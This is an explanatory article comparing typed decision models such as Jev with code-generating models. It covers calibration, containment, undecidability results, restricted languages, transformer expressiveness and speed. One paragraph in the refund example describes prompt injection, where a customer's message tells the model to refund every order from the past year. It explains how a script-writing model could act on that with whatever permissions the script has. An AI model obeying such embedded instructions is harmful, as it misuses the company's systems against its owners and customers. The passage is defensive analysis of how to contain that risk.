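# Whether Models That Write Code Are Less Reliable than Models That Return Only Typed Answers

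## The two kinds of model and what reliability means

Language models now make decisions inside other software, and developers connect them to it in two main ways. A code-generating model writes a program in a general programming language such as Python, which a computer then runs. A typed decision model picks among answers the developer fixed in advance, such as yes or no, one label from a list, or a level on a scale, and never writes free text. Code-generating models can do far more, but people disagree about whether they are also less reliable, partly because "reliable" covers several properties, and a model can have some without the others.

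The dispute became public in mid-September 2026, when TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, launched a typed decision model called Jev. Its founder, Diogo Almeida, argued in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that text is a bad medium for passing a judgement to software, because a string can hold a chat reply, a program, a refusal, an invented fact or a valid value. The receiving software has to parse and check the text, and some risk always remains that the model has strayed from its task. Jev returns only values of the types that the developer asked for, with probabilities. Almeida still saw a role for ordinary language models in chatbots and coding assistants that a person watches, and in problems such as mathematical proofs, where a machine can easily check each attempt and the model can keep trying. Almeida's objection was to using them for decisions that nobody reviews.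 A model that gets a task right 95% of the time can't automate it, Almeida wrote, if it gives no sign of when it is in the other 5%.

In a widely read comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a user called jacobgold argued the opposite: Jev had traded general generation for fast typed inference, whereas a model that writes code can do whatever a computer can do. This is right about range. A program can also print "yes" or "no", but Jev can't look up an order, work out a partial refund and write the reply. Range is separate from trustworthiness, though, so someone could fully accept jacobgold's point and still prefer Jev for a job that only needs a yes or a no.

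Jev gained a million users within a few days, according to *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (Deutscher, 2026). Microsoft followed in October with a model for routing, classification and similar calls, which *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes as a direct rival. OpenAI's service for "questions with bounded answers" became generally available on 22 October after a public beta, according to *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026). Google released its version on 11 November. TypeSafe calls the category "System One models", but "decision models" has largely replaced that name.

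### How a model writes text, and how Jev avoids it

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually among the likelier ones, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a reply of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole is a product of *n* factors:

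P(t₁, …, tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the tokens chosen before it, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The model generates essays, data records and Python scripts by this same process. The process doesn't guarantee valid Python; the model has only learned that valid Python is by far the most likely continuation of a request for Python.

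When an ordinary model writes "90% confident", those words are also tokens like any others. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the model's probability of producing them does not establish a 90% probability of being right. Much fraud screening and content moderation nonetheless uses numbers obtained this way.

Jev seems to answer without generating tokens one at a time. TypeSafe has not published the design, so Hume sent the model about 10,000 requests and looked at, among other things, how response times grew with longer inputs and what happened when the questions were reordered. On that evidence, the most likely design is an ordinary pretrained language model that stops after processing the prompt. A language model turns the whole prompt into an internal representation, a large set of numbers, before it writes its first token. A small added function can convert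 that representation directly into a probability for each permitted answer, and conventional code can then put the result in the format the caller wants. Hume calls this reconstruction speculative. Google has been more open about its own model. Two of its staff, quoted by Deutscher, wrote that it scores the options without token-by-token decoding.

### Types, schemas and general languages

In programming, a type is a set of permitted values and the operations that make sense on them. For example, a Boolean is true or false, and an enumeration is one label from a fixed list. A function that expects a number between 0 and 1 will crash on the word "probably" or, worse, return a nonsensical result.

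A schema applies the same idea to a whole record. It names the fields, gives each one a type, and may restrict the values further. A schema for refund requests might require a Boolean called `refund_requested`, an `amount` that is a number of at least zero, and a `reason` that is one of "duplicate charge", "faulty product" or "other". Developers usually write such records in JSON, a plain-text format for named fields and their values.

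A programming language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation that a computer can perform, given enough time and memory. In practice, this requires memory that can grow as needed and a way to repeat a step until some condition holds, with no limit set beforehand. Python has both, as does nearly every general-purpose language. Turing-completeness is the precise version of jacobgold's "whatever a computer can do", but it covers only calculation. For example, a Python script cannot issue a refund if it runs on a machine with no network connection or payment credentials.

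### What Jev accepts and returns

According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a request to Jev consists of a state, which is the material to judge, and a set of typed questions about it. The state can be a piece of text, a list of texts, or named fields such as a customer record. Questions come in three types.

In Jev, a yes/no question is called Noul, short for Bernoulli, according to *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026). (A Bernoulli distribution is the probability distribution of a single yes-or-no event.) The developer supplies a statement and gets back one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the statement is true. For a Choice question, the developer supplies a list of options, and Jev returns the chosen option, a probability for every option, and a separate confidence value. For a Score question, the developer supplies a scale with levels described in words,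 and Jev returns a position on the scale along with the probabilities and confidence.

Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, gives an example with illustrative numbers. The state is a message from a company that wants to sponsor a newsletter. A Noul question asks whether the message is a sponsorship inquiry (0.99). A Choice question sorts the product into developer tools, courses or unrelated, and "developer tools" gets 0.97. A Score question asks how specific the request is on three levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.0, 0.1 and 0.9. The returned score, 1.9, is the average of the levels weighted by their probabilities (0 × 0.0 + 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9). A few lines of ordinary code then send the rate card if the Noul answer exceeds 0.9 and the product is a developer tool, and otherwise put the message in a queue for a person.

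Jev evaluates every question separately against the same state, so its answers can contradict each other. For example, it could in principle give a high probability both to "the customer wants a refund" and to "the customer wants only an explanation", and the developer's code would have to detect the conflict.

TypeSafe AI also advises developers to ask only questions that a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to break up anything harder. In its example, a developer assesses a startup pitch by asking about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation separately, then combining the three scores with a formula. The developer's program, rather than the model, therefore combines the judgements, and that program is typically written in a Turing-complete language. Both kinds of system can thus include general code, but they differ in who wrote it, when, and whether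 anyone tested it before the customer's message came in.

OpenAI's interface supports the same three types, as Willison (2026), in *Release*, found when trying it, and so does Google's.

### From a typed answer to a general program

Between Jev and a Python-writing model lie several intermediate forms of output, and a running example helps to place them. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, use a customer message that reads: "I was charged twice for my subscription. I need a refund today." Suppose the subscription costs $20. From narrowest to most general, a model's output might look like this:

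| Form of output | What the model produces for this message | What the model gets to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Typed decision | `refund_requested: 0.93` | One number |
| Schema-bound JSON | A record with `refund_requested`, `amount` and `reason` | The value of each field |
| Tool call | `issue_refund(order="A-1841", amount=20)` | Which listed function to call, and with what arguments |
| Program in a restricted language | `if duplicate_charge and amount <= 50: refund` | Any rule the language can express, without open-ended loops or outside access |
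| Program in a general language | A Python script that searches the billing records and sends the money | Any computation, and any action the machine permits |

The three middle forms normally come from ordinary language models that write token by token. Developers can make such a model follow a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the required format. A schema may still allow a wide range of content. If `reason` is free text instead of one of three labels, the record passes the check whatever the model writes there.

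In a tool call, the model names one function and its arguments, and the surrounding software controls whether that function runs. Each call is narrow, but the software usually returns the result to the model, which then writes another call. Twenty such calls in a row can have a combined effect that no one planned.

Even a typed decision model becomes general if a developer runs it in a loop and feeds its answers back in. Willison describes a project called jevchat, in which Kyle Pena made Jev hold a conversation. At every step, the program has Jev choose the next symbol, given the user's question and the reply so far, and appends it to the reply. The result is a chatbot, though a terrible one. A typed model is therefore guaranteed to be narrow only within a single call, and any claim about its reliability has to specify the code around it.

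### Four senses of reliability

Well-formedness, the weakest of the four properties, means that the output has the required syntax and types. For Jev, this means returning a number between 0 and 1 under the name `refund_requested`. For a code-generating model, it means that the script is valid Python and doesn't make type errors such as adding a date to a dollar amount. Well-formed output can still be wrong, as when Jev gives a thank-you note a score of 0.93. Almeida's claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate is easiest to defend if it means only that Jev can't return malformed output.

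Correctness means that the answer is right, or that the program does what its owner wanted. The standard for a program is a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The refund script's specification would have to require that it refund the right customer, for the right charge, in the right amount, and only once. Jev makes a single judgement, but even that needs a clear definition, for example of whether "what is your refund policy?" counts as a request.

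A typed answer and a free-text answer to the same question can both be right, or both be wrong. A recorded test in Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) used a support ticket from a user whose incoming payouts kept bouncing and who had contractors to pay by Friday. The user wanted money, but not a refund. Jev, which returns typed answers, gave "is the customer asking for a refund?" a probability of 0.07. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary language model given the same questions as a text prompt, wrote "No". Both also sent the ticket to the billing team. One ticket isn't enough to rank the two models.

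A model has calibration if its stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the messages that it scores at 0.80, about 80% should turn out to be refund requests, and likewise for every other value:

P(the answer is yes | the model states *p*) = *p*

Suppose that passing a message to a clerk costs $2 and that a mistaken refund costs the full $20. If a message has probability *p* of being a real refund request, an automatic refund has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − *p*) dollars, which is less than the clerk's $2 when *p* exceeds 0.90. At 0.93 the expected loss is $1.40, so the software should issue the refund. Now suppose the model is overconfident, and only 80% of the messages it scores at 0.93 are real requests. The true expected loss on each of these messages is $4, twice the cost of the clerk, even though their scores are above the threshold. The model could still rank messages in a sensible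 order and get most of them right.

Calibration alone is not enough either. If 30% of all messages ask for refunds, a model that answers 0.30 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying them. A company also can't rely on a vendor's calibration figures for its own customers. Decision accuracy "still needs evaluation on the application's own tasks", according to the company profile in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

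Containment means that the surrounding system limits in advance the worst harm that any output can do. Suppose the fixed code pays at most $50 per order, once, and only to the card that the customer originally used. With 1,000 eligible orders, wrong answers can cost at most $50,000, even if Jev returns 1.0 for every message, and the developer can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the model. The developer can also go through the possible answers beforehand. The four questions that came with the Jevals ticket required a choice of one of four teams, two yes/no answers, and a choice of one of four levels of frustration. If the code uses only the most likely answer to each question, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 combinations, which is few enough for a person to decide what should happen in each.

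Containment depends mostly on the surrounding code. A yes/no answer is poorly contained if it triggers a function that deletes accounts. A Python script is fairly well contained if it runs in a sealed environment and can affect the outside only through a refund function with a $50 limit. Narrow outputs are easier to contain, but a careless developer can still fail to contain them.

### One message, two designs

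In the first design, a program receives the message about the double charge, sends it to Jev along with the question, and gets back 0.93. Fixed code then checks that the number is above 0.90, that the order is recent, that the amount is under the limit and that nobody has refunded it. If every check passes, the code issues the refund. Otherwise it sends the message to a clerk.

Several things can go wrong:

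- Jev misjudges the message. "I don't want a refund, I want the thing to work" contains all the vocabulary of a refund request.
- The developer asks the wrong question. "Does the message mention a refund?" is easier to answer than "Does the customer want one?", and it sends money to people who were only curious.
- The permitted answers leave out the true one. A customer who wants store credit fits neither yes nor no very well, and the probability has to go somewhere.
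- The probabilities are off, or the threshold is, and the same small error repeats across thousands of messages.
- The fixed code has a bug. It might refund the most recent charge when the duplicate was an earlier one, or pay again after a lost network reply.
- A customer learns which phrases push the number up.

A score of 0.93 means that the customer is probably *asking* for a refund. However accurate that score is, the system checks whether the company really charged the customer twice only if the developer included that check. Jev also gives no reason for its score, so a clerk can't tell why a message scored 0.93. Willison found this uncomfortable, even though a text model's explanation of its own decision may be worthless. When Willison asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "Good city?", Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest, and finding out what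 drove the ranking would require more experiments.

In the second design, a code-generating model reads the message and writes a script that finds the customer's account, searches the billing records, identifies and refunds the duplicate charge, and drafts a reply. If the script finds only one charge, it can report that and offer to look further. If the second charge was in another currency, it can convert the amount. Nobody had to foresee either case, which is the strength jacobgold had in mind.

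A model that writes code can fail in more varied ways than one that returns only typed answers. Its script may not run at all, or may call a billing function that doesn't exist. Those errors are usually easy to notice, and they do little harm if they happen before any payment is made. A crash after the payment but before the script has recorded it is worse, because a second attempt will pay again. Errors that go unnoticed are worse still. A script may refund $2,000 for a $20 charge because it passes the amount in cents to a function that expects dollars, even though every value has the right type. A script that looks up customers by surname alone may refund the wrong person.

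A customer may also put instructions in the message, such as a demand to refund every order of the past year. Programmers call this prompt injection when the model obeys text it should only judge. Jev is vulnerable to it too, but an attacker can at most make it return a high number, and the fixed code still applies its limits. If the model writes a script instead, the attacker may be able to do anything the script has permission to do, which could include reading other customers' records. The script also gives no probability; it either pays the refund or doesn't. If the model adds that it is 93% sure, that figure is generated text like the rest of its output.

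A company can combine the two designs. A code-generating model can write the fixed code once, a developer can test it on a few thousand old messages, and Jev can supply the 0.93 for each new one. The program stays the same for every customer, whereas in the pure script design each message may be handled by a program that nobody has run before.

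## What theory says about checking programs and typed answers

Testing refund code on a few thousand old messages shows only that it works on those messages. A tool that could read any program and always report correctly whether that program can ever pay the wrong amount would give stronger assurance. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, mathematicians proved that nobody can build such a tool for programs in a general language. The proof doesn't make generated code uncheckable. Theory also limits how much work typed decision models can do before they answer.

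### The halting problem

One of the simplest questions about a program's behaviour is whether it ever finishes. The halting problem is to find one method that always answers this question correctly, for any program and any input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that hasn't stopped after a week might be about to finish or might never finish.

The proof that no such method exists goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose that someone had written the method as a function, `halts(program, input)`, which always returns true or false. Then anyone could write this:

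```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. (A spell-checker, for example, can take its own source code as input.) If `halts` returns true, `contrary` loops forever; otherwise, it finishes at once.

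When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns true for this case and finishes if `halts` returns false. Either answer is wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

### Rice's theorem

A refund department might not care much about halting, because it can stop any script that runs for more than ten seconds, but the same obstacle affects almost every other question about what programs do. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on the output that a program gives for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

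Take the property "never refunds more than $50", and suppose that a function `safe(program)` could decide it for every program. To find out whether some program M halts on an input w, a programmer could build this:

```python
def wrapper(message):
    simulate(M, w)    # run M on w, ignore the result
    refund(60)
```

If M halts on w, `wrapper` reaches its second line and refunds $60, so it is unsafe. If M runs forever, `wrapper` never refunds anything, so it is safe. The answer from `safe(wrapper)` would therefore show whether M halts on w, and no method can do that for every M and w. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property. The programmer replaces the $60 refund with a program that has the property if an endless loop lacks it, or one that lacks the property if an endless loop has it.

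Both theorems rule out a method that judges every program correctly, but many individual programs are easy to judge. A script that makes only one payment through the line `refund(min(amount, 50))` can't pay more than $50, whatever happened earlier in the script. Researchers have also proved much deeper properties of large programs, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. Language models now write some proofs of this kind.

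A checking tool can also be useful without deciding every case. It can label each program "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and Rice's theorem only means that some programs must get the third label. A programmer who has spent a week on a correct program will resent a tool that can't confirm it, but a model can rewrite a rejected script in seconds. A company that uses generated code can therefore choose to run only the scripts that the tool has proved safe.

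If the developer limits both the running time and the length of the input, the question becomes decidable in principle, because only finitely many cases remain. There are usually too many to try one at a time, so checking tools translate the question into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some input breaks the rule, then search for a solution. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every such formula. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity.

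The search does not have to take exponential time, even in the worst case. OpenAI showed this in October 2026 by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed was true. The practical effect is small so far, because the new algorithm's running time for a formula with n variables is still 2 to a power that grows almost as fast as n. Existing solvers already handle many large formulas from real software, and Fortnow predicted on the blog Computational Complexity that the new algorithm will never beat their search methods.

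Rice's theorem applies equally to programs that people write, including the fixed code between Jev and the payment system. But the company checks that code only once, whereas a model that writes a script for each message gives the company a new program to check every time.

### What a finite set of answers buys

Suppose Jev answers ten three-option questions about every message, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of answers. If the fixed code acts only on the chosen options, the developer can run it on all of them before launch. At one millisecond each, this takes about a minute. The developer can check that no combination makes the code both refund an order and ship a replacement, and that contradictory answers always go to a clerk. These tests cover every set of answers that Jev could return, including any it might give to a malicious message or after TypeSafe replaces the model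 with a new version.

Fixed code usually reads other data too, such as the price of the order, and the developer has to cover those values. If the code only compares a probability with 0.90, two cases are enough to cover it, but if the code multiplies ten probabilities together, no short list of cases is enough.

The number of combinations also triples with each added question. Twenty questions give about 3.5 billion, which would take 40 days to test at the same speed, and thirty would take about 6,500 years. The developer can avoid this growth by keeping parts of the code separate. If three groups of ten questions control three unconnected parts of the program, 3 × 59,049 = 177,147 tests cover the whole program.

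These tests can't show that Jev gives the right answers to a particular message. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸⁶ possible 200-character messages. Somebody would also have to supply the correct answers for each one, because there is no formula for deciding whether a message means "the customer wants a refund". Testing every combination of answers can therefore establish containment, but Jev may still choose the wrong outcome for a particular customer, even if the company has good reasons to allow each of the 59,049 outcomes for some customer.

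A developer can't list every possible output of a model that writes Python. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens, and even if only a tiny fraction are valid scripts, there are too many to test in advance. The developer has to reason about programs in general, so Rice's theorem applies.

### Languages that give up generality to stay checkable

A developer who needs more than a list of options can have the model write in a language less expressive than Python. Language designers have long limited what programs can express so that tools can guarantee certain properties of every program in the language.

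In a total functional language, every program finishes on every input. Agda, which mathematicians also use to check proofs, is total by default. The compiler typically accepts a function that calls itself only if each call works on a smaller piece of the input. For example, a function that processes a list may call itself on the list without its first item. Because the list is finite, the calls eventually stop. The compiler also rejects some programs that would always finish, because its check can't prove that they do.

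A total language also can't express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language, and no better compiler could change this. If the language could express its interpreter, it could also express a function g that runs a program on the program's own text and adds 1 to the result. But g would then have to return a number equal to itself plus 1 when applied to its own text, which is impossible.

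Some questions about a program's behaviour remain undecidable even in a total language, where every program halts. Such a language can express a function that takes a number n, simulates a given Python program for n steps, and returns 1 if the program has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This function returns 0 for every n exactly when the Python program runs forever, so no tool can decide in general whether a function in a total language always returns 0. For the same reason, a property such as "never refunds more than $50" can be undecidable in a total language.

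Datalog is a language for deriving facts from tables of data. A fraud team might use it to define linked accounts, which either share a payment card or are connected through other linked accounts:

```
linked(X, Y) :- same_card(X, Y).
linked(X, Z) :- linked(X, Y), linked(Y, Z).
```

The software applies these rules until they produce nothing new. The rules can't create new accounts, so 1,000 accounts give at most a million linked pairs, and the process has to stop. For a fixed set of rules, the running time grows at most polynomially with the data. Basic Datalog can't even add two prices, because the sum might not be in the tables. Many practical versions allow arithmetic, but they must then restrict it in some other way or lose the guarantee that the process will stop. Even for basic Datalog, no method can determine in every case whether two sets of rules always produce the same results.

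Linux uses a different approach for eBPF programs, which do jobs such as filtering network traffic inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there could crash the whole machine. Before Linux loads such a program, a verifier examines its possible paths and tracks the range of values each variable could hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will end and will touch only permitted memory. The verifier stops after examining a million instructions, so it rejects some harmless programs, and developers sometimes have to rearrange correct code until it passes. The verifier is also a complicated program, and security researchers have found exploitable bugs in it. It doesn't check whether a filter blocks the right traffic.

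Cedar, which Amazon developed for rules about who may do what, is narrower still. A Cedar policy might look like this:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.amount <= 50 && !resource.refunded };
```

Cedar has no loops and no functions that call themselves. Its rules are simple enough that a tool can translate them into logical formulas and prove statements about every possible request, for example that a revised set of policies allows nothing the old set forbade. No tool can decide behavioural properties like this one for all Python programs. But a Cedar policy can't add up a customer's refunds for the month. The application has to calculate the total and pass it in, and the analysis doesn't cover that code.

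A language can also limit what programs can access, separately from what they can compute. Peter Verhas argued for this in *Why I Don't Want an LLM Generating Java Business Logic* (DZone, September 2026). A rule for approving orders might need six operations, such as loading an order and checking the customer's tier. A model that writes the rule in Java also gets access to files, network connections and every payment library on the machine, and Verhas points out that a more competent model would have the same access. Verhas would instead have the model write in a small language that offers only the operations the company's programmers chose to expose. Rules written in Java are also hard to review, according to Verhas, because the manager who knows the discount rules can't read the code and the programmer doesn't know whether the thresholds are right.

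A sandbox that starts with no permissions and adds a single refund function restricts a Python script in much the same way as the small language would, so Verhas is too harsh in grouping sandboxes with other attempts to list everything that is forbidden. Verhas's point about readability is stronger. Neither a sandbox nor a small language makes a program correct. A program written in a language with six safe operations and unrestricted loops can still run forever or approve the wrong order.

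### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of an input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. One trip through the layers is called a forward pass. An ordinary model makes one forward pass for each token it writes, whereas Jev, if Hume's reconstruction is right, makes only one for its whole answer. A longer message gives Jev more tokens to process in parallel but no more sequential steps.

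Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of logical gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is its longest chain of gates from input to output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. Many problems are in TC⁰, including counting, sorting, multiplication and division.

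A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰ in one pass (Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, 2023). This assumes that the model stores each number with a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, just enough to count positions. Widening the layers doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length (Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 2025). Adding layers as the input grows probably does help, even if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

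Finding the final order of five differently coloured cups in a row, given a list of moves that rearrange them, is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. If every move amounts to an even number of swaps, there are 60 possible final orders, so a developer could give this problem to Jev as a Choice question with 60 options. A child could solve it by following the moves one at a time. A circuit can instead combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which needs a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. Problems solvable at that depth with two-input gates form the class NC¹, and the cup problem is among the hardest of them. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no fixed transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

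This result alone is consistent with a model being wrong only on rare inputs. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved the stronger result that on long random lists of moves, a single pass does essentially no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. They also trained small transformers on the problem. Models that wrote down the running result after each move were always right on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this working with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models trained to answer without any working could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

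The team's test of larger models is weaker evidence for the theory. Qwen3-32B, an open model, solved 62% of four-move problems when it could write out its reasoning and at most 3% when it couldn't. But without writing out its reasoning, it did equally badly on easier versions that a single pass can solve in principle. With only four moves, the theoretical limit is unlikely to explain its failures.

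He and colleagues apply their result to Jev by name. They argue that a single pass is enough for its intended tasks, such as classification and routing, so a reasoning model would generate a chain of tokens that adds nothing. They also argue that on problems like the cups, Jev's answers would be guesses, however TypeSafe trained it. The claim about the intended tasks is an assumption, since nobody has a mathematical definition of "wants a refund" to analyse, but it fits TypeSafe's advice to ask only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds. The claim about problems like the cups could matter in business, because working out which of five accounts holds a disputed sum after a long series of swaps is as hard as the cup problem, even though the answer is one of five labels.

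The theory doesn't account for every weakness of a one-pass model. Jev has a documented weakness at arithmetic, even though addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰. Suitable weights can exist without training finding them. He et al. saw this on one of their easier problems, where perfect accuracy was possible in one pass but their trained models reached 25%.

#### The assumptions and their status

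The cup result assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most researchers believe this, but He and colleagues listed it as an open question in September 2026. (Their accuracy bound uses a slightly stronger assumption, that circuits fail at every sufficiently large length.) Similar limits on other problems rest on similar assumptions. Unless TC⁰ contains all of P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, a single pass can't always determine whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) that even whether TC⁰ equals P is an open question.

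Several famous conjectures were refuted or proved that autumn, so a status from August or September could easily be out of date. Neither the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis nor the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that the VP ≠ VNP proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (November 2026) lists the chain of classes from AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, through TC⁰ up to P, and marks only the first two classes as proven to be different.

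One limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If the model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, however long the input is, one pass can't go beyond AC⁰. These circuits provably can't determine whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and on random strings they do barely better than chance. All of these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any fixed input length, a large enough circuit could store every answer.

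#### What intermediate tokens add

A model that writes tokens before its answer can use them as working memory. How much this helps depends on how many it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the middle rows of this table, and their 2025 paper covers the logarithmic case:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
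| About n | The cup problem and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the idea behind the last row. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at each step. The transformer writes a token for each step to record what the machine did. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the recorded moves, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. The constructions use idealised transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. They explain why jevchat, which feeds each symbol that Jev chooses into the next call, isn't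 subject to the limit on a single call.

### Handing the work to an interpreter

A code-generating model can escape the limit with very few tokens. This Python fragment solves the cup problem:

```python
for move in moves:
    cups = [cups[i] for i in move]
```

The fragment is the same length for ten moves or ten million. The interpreter, the software that runs Python, carries out the moves one by one and can take as many steps as the list requires. The model only has to turn the question into code, which it can do in a fixed number of forward passes. Without the interpreter, a fixed number of passes would limit the model to problems in TC⁰.

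A typed model can get past the limits of a single pass in the same way if somebody else writes the loop. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) analysed a model that only answers whether two points in a network are directly linked. An outside program keeps a list of the points it has reached, asks the model about the links that lead from them, and continues until it finds the destination or runs out of points. Together, the program and the model can decide whether any route exists. No single pass can do this for all networks, assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain NL. NL is a class of problems that need very little memory, and route-finding is among the hardest of them. The model only answers yes or no, which Jev could do through Noul questions.

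Gai and colleagues also tried to train the model to do the outside program's work. On competition mathematics, a small version of Qwen3 reached 43.6% when a program organised 85 calls to it and combined the results. After training on records of those runs, the same model levelled off near 36% when it had to answer in one go. A model more than twice as large closed the gap. These models wrote text, so we can infer little from the experiment about Jev's accuracy, but it suggests that a surrounding program can improve results in a way that training on records of its runs doesn't easily replace.

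A typed model with a suitable loop around it can therefore compute anything a code-generating model can. However, a developer has to foresee the need for that loop, whereas a code-generating model can write one when an unexpected problem arises. The company then has an unreviewed program to which Rice's theorem applies.

### Typed calls inside an ordinary program

A system made of narrow, well-behaved calls can still behave badly. A program that makes typed calls can contain any loop that Python allows, so the whole system is Turing-complete. For example, a program might reword a reply to a customer, ask Jev whether it is now polite enough, and repeat until the answer is yes. This program may never finish, even though every call returns a valid value.

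Containment can still hold when a program includes typed calls, if the surrounding program is simple enough. The developer checks that the program stays within its limits whatever permitted answer each call returns. This extends the 59,049-case test to answers that arrive at different points in the program. Types make the check practical because each call adds only a few branches.

The more decisions a program needs, the less likely it is to be entirely correct, because each decision is another chance for error. If a program needs n decisions, each is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then all of them are right with probability pⁿ. For twenty decisions at 98% accuracy each, that is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about a third of cases contain at least one mistake. To get all twenty right 98% of the time, each decision would have to be about 99.9% accurate.

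Real errors are seldom independent. Jev evaluates its questions separately, but it uses the same model and the same message each time, so a sarcastic message could cause errors on several questions at once. Suppose that 4% of messages are so confusing that every answer is a coin toss, and that Jev is always right on the rest. Each decision is still 98% accurate on average, since 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. But all twenty are now right about 96% of the time, and the mistakes are concentrated in the confusing messages, with about ten errors each. With no assumption about correlation, the probability that all twenty are right could be anywhere from 60%, if no message has more than one error, to 98%, if the errors always occur together.

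Correlated errors help in a long series of decisions, but they make mistakes harder to catch by repeating the question. Suppose a developer asks the same question in three wordings and takes the majority answer. If each wording fails 2% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If all three wordings fail on the same messages, the majority is still wrong 2% of the time.

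Calibrated probabilities for single answers don't guarantee a calibrated probability for the combination either. If the errors aren't independent, multiplying Jev's probabilities can give the wrong probability that all the answers are right, even if each one is perfectly calibrated. Jev returns no joint probability, so a developer who wants to know how often a twenty-question process gets all the answers right has to measure it on real cases.

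## Measurements of speed and cost

A typed decision model is fast because it computes its answer in a single pass, which also limits what it can compute. The time saved depends mainly on how many tokens an ordinary language model would have written instead.

### Why choosing is faster than writing

A language model reads a prompt much faster than it writes a reply of the same length, because it reads the whole prompt in one forward pass but needs another pass for each token it writes. In every pass, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory, but it fetches them only once even if the model reads fifty tokens in that pass. A model with 27 billion weights, compressed to a little under five bits each, takes up about 16 GB. The RTX 3090, a graphics card that many hobbyists use to run models at home, can fetch about 936 GB per second, so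 one pass takes at least 17 milliseconds however fast the arithmetic is.

The time to produce a written answer is therefore roughly

T = T_read + n × t_token

where T_read is the time to read the prompt, n is the number of tokens written, and t_token is the time for each further pass. A typed model replaces the second term with the time it takes to score the permitted answers. It can score the answers to many questions in parallel, because no answer has to wait for another.

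In September 2026, InsiderLLM's *Jev Mode on a 3090* compared the two methods on the same graphics card and model, Qwen3.6-27B. The test used llama.cpp, a program for running language models on personal computers, with an unofficial modification that scores all the labels in a schema at once. The model classified 47 messages to an AI assistant, choosing one of four labels for each of three fields. It wrote its answers in four formats of different lengths, and in a separate run it only scored the labels.

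| How the model answered | Tokens written | Mean time | Time relative to scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4.5 | 0.392 s | 1.3 |
| Compact JSON | 19.7 | 0.782 s | 2.6 |
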